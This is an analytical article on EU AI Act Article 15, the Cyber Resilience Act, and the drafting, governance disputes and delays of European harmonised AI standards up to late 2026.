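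In July 2026, the European Union copied the rule into Article 42 of the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact. Normally, the manufacturer follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure for both laws. For cybersecurity, some products that the Cyber Resilience Act lists as important or critical must instead go through that act's stricter procedures.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits the JRC's emphasis on the whole system. It requires products to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, and counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Researchers know how to fool almost any neural network, but an outsider has a practical way to do so on the public website and not at the benefits office.

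The website may not be able to use this route, though, because the law covers products, and a service that people reach only through a browser can fall outside it. Medical devices and cars are excluded because they have their own rules. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 applies only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties begin for Annex III systems.

### Unclear terms and unreliable standards

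Scholars of law and machine learning have objected that Article 15 is hard to apply because its terms are unclear. The article uses "robustness" for errors and faults and "cybersecurity" for attacks, whereas machine-learning researchers and the JRC's 2020 report use "robustness" for both. An engineer who reads that a model has been tested for robustness therefore can't tell from the word alone which legal duty the test supports. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph, but in another it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, which could be far more expensive to achieve. It requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle without stating how much variation is tolerable.

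Even the attacker is hard to define. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", but a claimant who uploads a doctored document to the benefits website is authorised to use it. Article 15 must presumably cover this person, since adversarial examples often arrive through ordinary use, but the wording does not make this clear.

In the JRC's risk assessment, a provider can give the vague terms a definite meaning for one product by writing down which attackers it expects, which failures would matter and how it will measure them. But the provider also decides what result is good enough, and an authority may later disagree.

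Federica Casarosa worries instead that the Act leaves the details to standards that may not deserve trust. ENISA has only a seat on an advisory forum. CEN and CENELEC sit on the same forum, so they advise on the standardisation requests they receive. If standards are lacking, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Casarosa objects that the Act gives outside experts little part in writing these rules and sets no timetable for revising them.

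Article 15 covers attacks on systems in use, although Casarosa also argues that it deals only with training. It covers adversarial examples, which are attacks on a model in use, and the final text's "confidentiality attacks" would naturally include Casarosa's example of an attacker who reconstructs a model by observing its predictions. ENISA's role is also somewhat larger than the essay suggests, because the agency prepares EU cybersecurity certification schemes, and Article 42 lets a certificate under such a scheme count towards Article 15.

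The concern about outdated rules is more serious. Junklewitz and colleagues want providers to reassess their security continuously, which would help a careful company notice that attackers had changed their methods. But a company gains the presumption of conformity by following the cited standard, even if attackers have learned new methods since it was published. The draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, listed in the catalogue as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), will therefore need regular revision if it is to protect other people as well as the companies that follow it.

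## Standards for the AI Act: the 2023 analysis and the 2024 policy brief

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, were already writing AI standards. JTC 21 could save years by adopting some of them if they covered what the Act requires.

*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), which Junklewitz co-authored, compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements in the draft law. Such a comparison has to check what each document requires as well as what it covers. A document on AI security may describe data poisoning at length, but if it only recommends precautions, a provider can ignore all of them and still claim to follow it.

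According to the report's abstract, the international standards partly covered the Act's requirements, and JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. The authors highlighted areas that needed more attention and, where they could, named further existing standards or suggested additions to the scope of the planned European ones.

The report appeared on 17 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so it measured coverage of a text that was still changing. Lawmakers later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to Article 15, for example. The abstract describes the analysis as independent, but it was independent only of the standards bodies and not of the Commission, since co-author Salvatore Scalzo was from DG CNECT.

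In January 2023, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, again including Junklewitz, had similarly studied standards and certification criteria from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (2023), found highly relevant technical content in several of the documents, some of which filled gaps that earlier studies had identified. An IEEE document cannot itself be a harmonised standard, because only a recognised European standards body can produce one, but JTC 21 could borrow from it.

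### What the 2024 brief took from the earlier reports

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the October 2024 policy brief, describes what the finished standards should look like. Junklewitz was not an author, but the brief cites two reports he co-wrote, the 2023 analysis and that year's cybersecurity report, and takes an important idea from each.

The 2023 analysis points out that international AI standards tend to protect the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom AI affects. They also define risk differently. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad for the organisation's aims, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

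A company selling recruitment software might calculate that wrongly rejecting a few older applicants costs it almost nothing, because they rarely find out. That is a small risk to the company's aims but a serious one under the Act, because those applicants lose the chance of a job. This difference was one reason the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act. The 2023 finding of partial coverage was therefore too encouraging. Adding a few clauses will not fix a standard that covers the right subjects but serves the wrong purpose.

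The brief adopts the cybersecurity report's idea that security objectives belong mainly at the level of the whole system, especially when fixes to the model or its data cannot be expected to work perfectly. But it omits the warning by Junklewitz and colleagues in that report that some high-risk systems might be unable to comply at all.

### Six qualities of a good standard

Soler Garrido and colleagues list six qualities that they expect of harmonised standards in every technical area:

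- The standards should deal with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- They should cover the product as well as the organisation that makes it, from the first design to monitoring and updates after sale.
- They should set clear requirements. A document containing only advice cannot support the presumption of conformity, but a long list of abstract requirements would also do more harm than good.
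- They should apply across sectors, with additional requirements for particular kinds of system where necessary, such as those that analyse images.
- They should reflect the state of the art. Existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI, and the new ones should work for a high-risk product built on a general-purpose model.
- They should fit together, refer to one another and make clear where one requirement conflicts with another.

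The authors say that no general standard can prescribe the right measures for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity in every system. A maximum error rate that makes sense for a program that ranks CVs, for example, would be meaningless for one that controls a power grid. The authors therefore want standards to regulate how providers choose their measures, which criteria they apply, how they test the result and what evidence they keep.

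A harmonised standard is therefore unlikely to supply the pass mark that Article 15 lacks. It will instead describe how the provider should set and justify one. This is sensible, but it leaves room for disagreement, yet under the Commission's own criteria for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable.

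In February 2025, four months after the brief, about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the JRC applied these criteria to all the drafts. The European Commission reports that the main problems were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. The brief had recommended improvements on nearly all of these points, so the committee had either not yet incorporated its advice into the drafts or found it hard to follow.

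### Advice on robustness and cybersecurity

Soler Garrido and colleagues want robustness standards to help providers choose a metric that suits the product's use and risks, and to specify the conditions under which they must test the product. The maker of the recruitment software might run the same 1,000 CVs through the program in different layouts, with spelling mistakes and scanning errors, and count how many applicants drop off the shortlist. The standard would not set a maximum, so the company would have to choose one before the test, explain why it is low enough for people seeking work, and record the result.

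Some international standards can help with this. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. One part of the series covers formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof discussed in the 2020 report. A company can use such standards to measure a product's robustness, but not to determine how robust the product must be to protect the people it affects.

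According to the 2024 policy brief, existing cybersecurity standards such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family can protect much of the ordinary computing infrastructure. Attacks specific to AI need new requirements, because most of the current work on them offers only guidance. The brief calls for a standard that requires each provider to assess security risks, plan how to reduce them, and test whether the product meets defined security objectives. It advises against a fixed list of defences because new attacks keep appearing.

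For the recruitment software, one objective might be to stop applicants from improving their ranking with text hidden from human readers. The provider could retrain the model, remove hidden text before the model reads the CV, or both. The tester would submit doctored CVs to the complete product and check the rankings. This is how the system-level approach of the 2023 cybersecurity report would work in practice.

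The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, follows some of this advice. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope covers technical and organisational measures, appropriate to the risks, over the system's whole life. The scope includes all the attacks named in the final Article 15. But the project entry from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, describes the draft as dealing with cybersecurity specific to AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity".

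That makes the drafting manageable, since good standards for passwords and encryption already exist. It also means that a provider cannot rely on prEN 18282 alone and must handle conventional security separately, for example through the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Objections to regulating through standards

European standards bodies are used to questions such as how much weight a ladder must bear. Under the AI Act, they also face questions about fundamental rights, and critics doubt that private organisations like these should answer them.

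The difficulty is easy to see with bias, the subject of the draft standard prEN 18283. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have the required experience. A program that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects men at twice the rate of women. To select both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject qualified men, accept unqualified women, or do both. A standard that required or prohibited equal rates would settle a dispute about equality that people normally expect legislators and courts to decide, while one that left the choice open would let the software company decide. The more prescriptive standards recommended in the brief would require the committee to make more of these choices.

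Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, took its objections to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the Commission must ensure that harmonised standards are drafted in an open and balanced way, because the EU Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It also argued that large technology companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what the committee's minutes and working documents contain.

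The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the drafting and reviews every standard before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament and the member states can formally object. These checks let public institutions reject a committee's choices more easily than replace them with better ones. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements.

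In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argues that releasing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Under this position, people can read a standard that binds them but cannot find out who proposed it or what the committee rejected.

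The Commission also disputes the claim that industry dominates JTC 21. In a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check this figure because the membership list does not show the experts' employers, and "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. A head count also does not measure influence, because a large company can pay someone to work on a draft every week.

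The EU does pay for some representation, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for their work on all kinds of standards. Both are active in JTC 21, and the ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to the first finished standard from the beginning.

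Measures to speed up the work may have reduced the value of that access. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment on a draft, ended in approval. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so a consumer group could identify a serious flaw during the enquiry and still see the flawed version published. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the same package called for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, which favours those who could afford to take part from the start.

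On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, but stressed the importance of transparency. In April, she had written in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that "important issues remain to be addressed", including access to minutes and lists of participants. Her decision does not settle whether private bodies should be making choices about fundamental rights.

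Small firms complain that they have few people to send to committee meetings and must then find, buy and apply the resulting standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the cybersecurity draft at €149.80 or more. Ten documents at that price would cost about €1,500, probably much less than the staff time needed to apply them. The Court's 2024 ruling may remove some of the purchase cost once the Commission has cited a standard, but it does not reduce the staff time.

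According to the 2024 policy brief, clear standards save small firms effort because each firm no longer has to work out for itself what the law means. Small firms also have some influence over the drafting, since Small Business Standards, an association that represents them, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. In 2026, the European Union extended a simplified way of setting up a quality management system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms. These firms must still meet the requirements for the product itself, including those in Article 15.

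### Delay and the position in late 2026

The brief warned that the work was going more slowly than expected. JTC 21 had listed 37 activities in support of the Act, and its members had often struggled to agree on what a new standard should cover. The authors wanted the standards published well before the original deadline of August 2026, so that companies would have time to prepare.

In June 2025, the European Commission replaced its 2023 standardisation request with one written for the final text of the Act, but this did not make up for the lost time. CEN and CENELEC must now report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

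The first standard written for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and applied from 14 October, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The draft on risk management, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft ran until 15 July in Germany. Other important standards were still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité.

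| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry, from May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry, to July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging; transparency; human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development, July 2026 |
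| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the quality management standard "changes everything". The standard is useful, but it deals with the provider's procedures. A company could follow it conscientiously and still sell recruitment software that hidden text can fool. The standards that deal most directly with that problem, on risk management and cybersecurity, were among those still unfinished. No European draft on the Luxembourg list of major projects has "robustness" in its title.

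In July 2026, the European Union postponed the duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

The quality management standard took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management and cybersecurity standards would be cited in spring 2027, giving makers of Annex III systems about seven months to apply them. That is a short time, and the Commission could still find fault with a standard after CEN and CENELEC have published it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications and might issue guidance instead. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if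 standards are missing, unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without ever going through a conformity assessment. Its maker would have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the program more secure.
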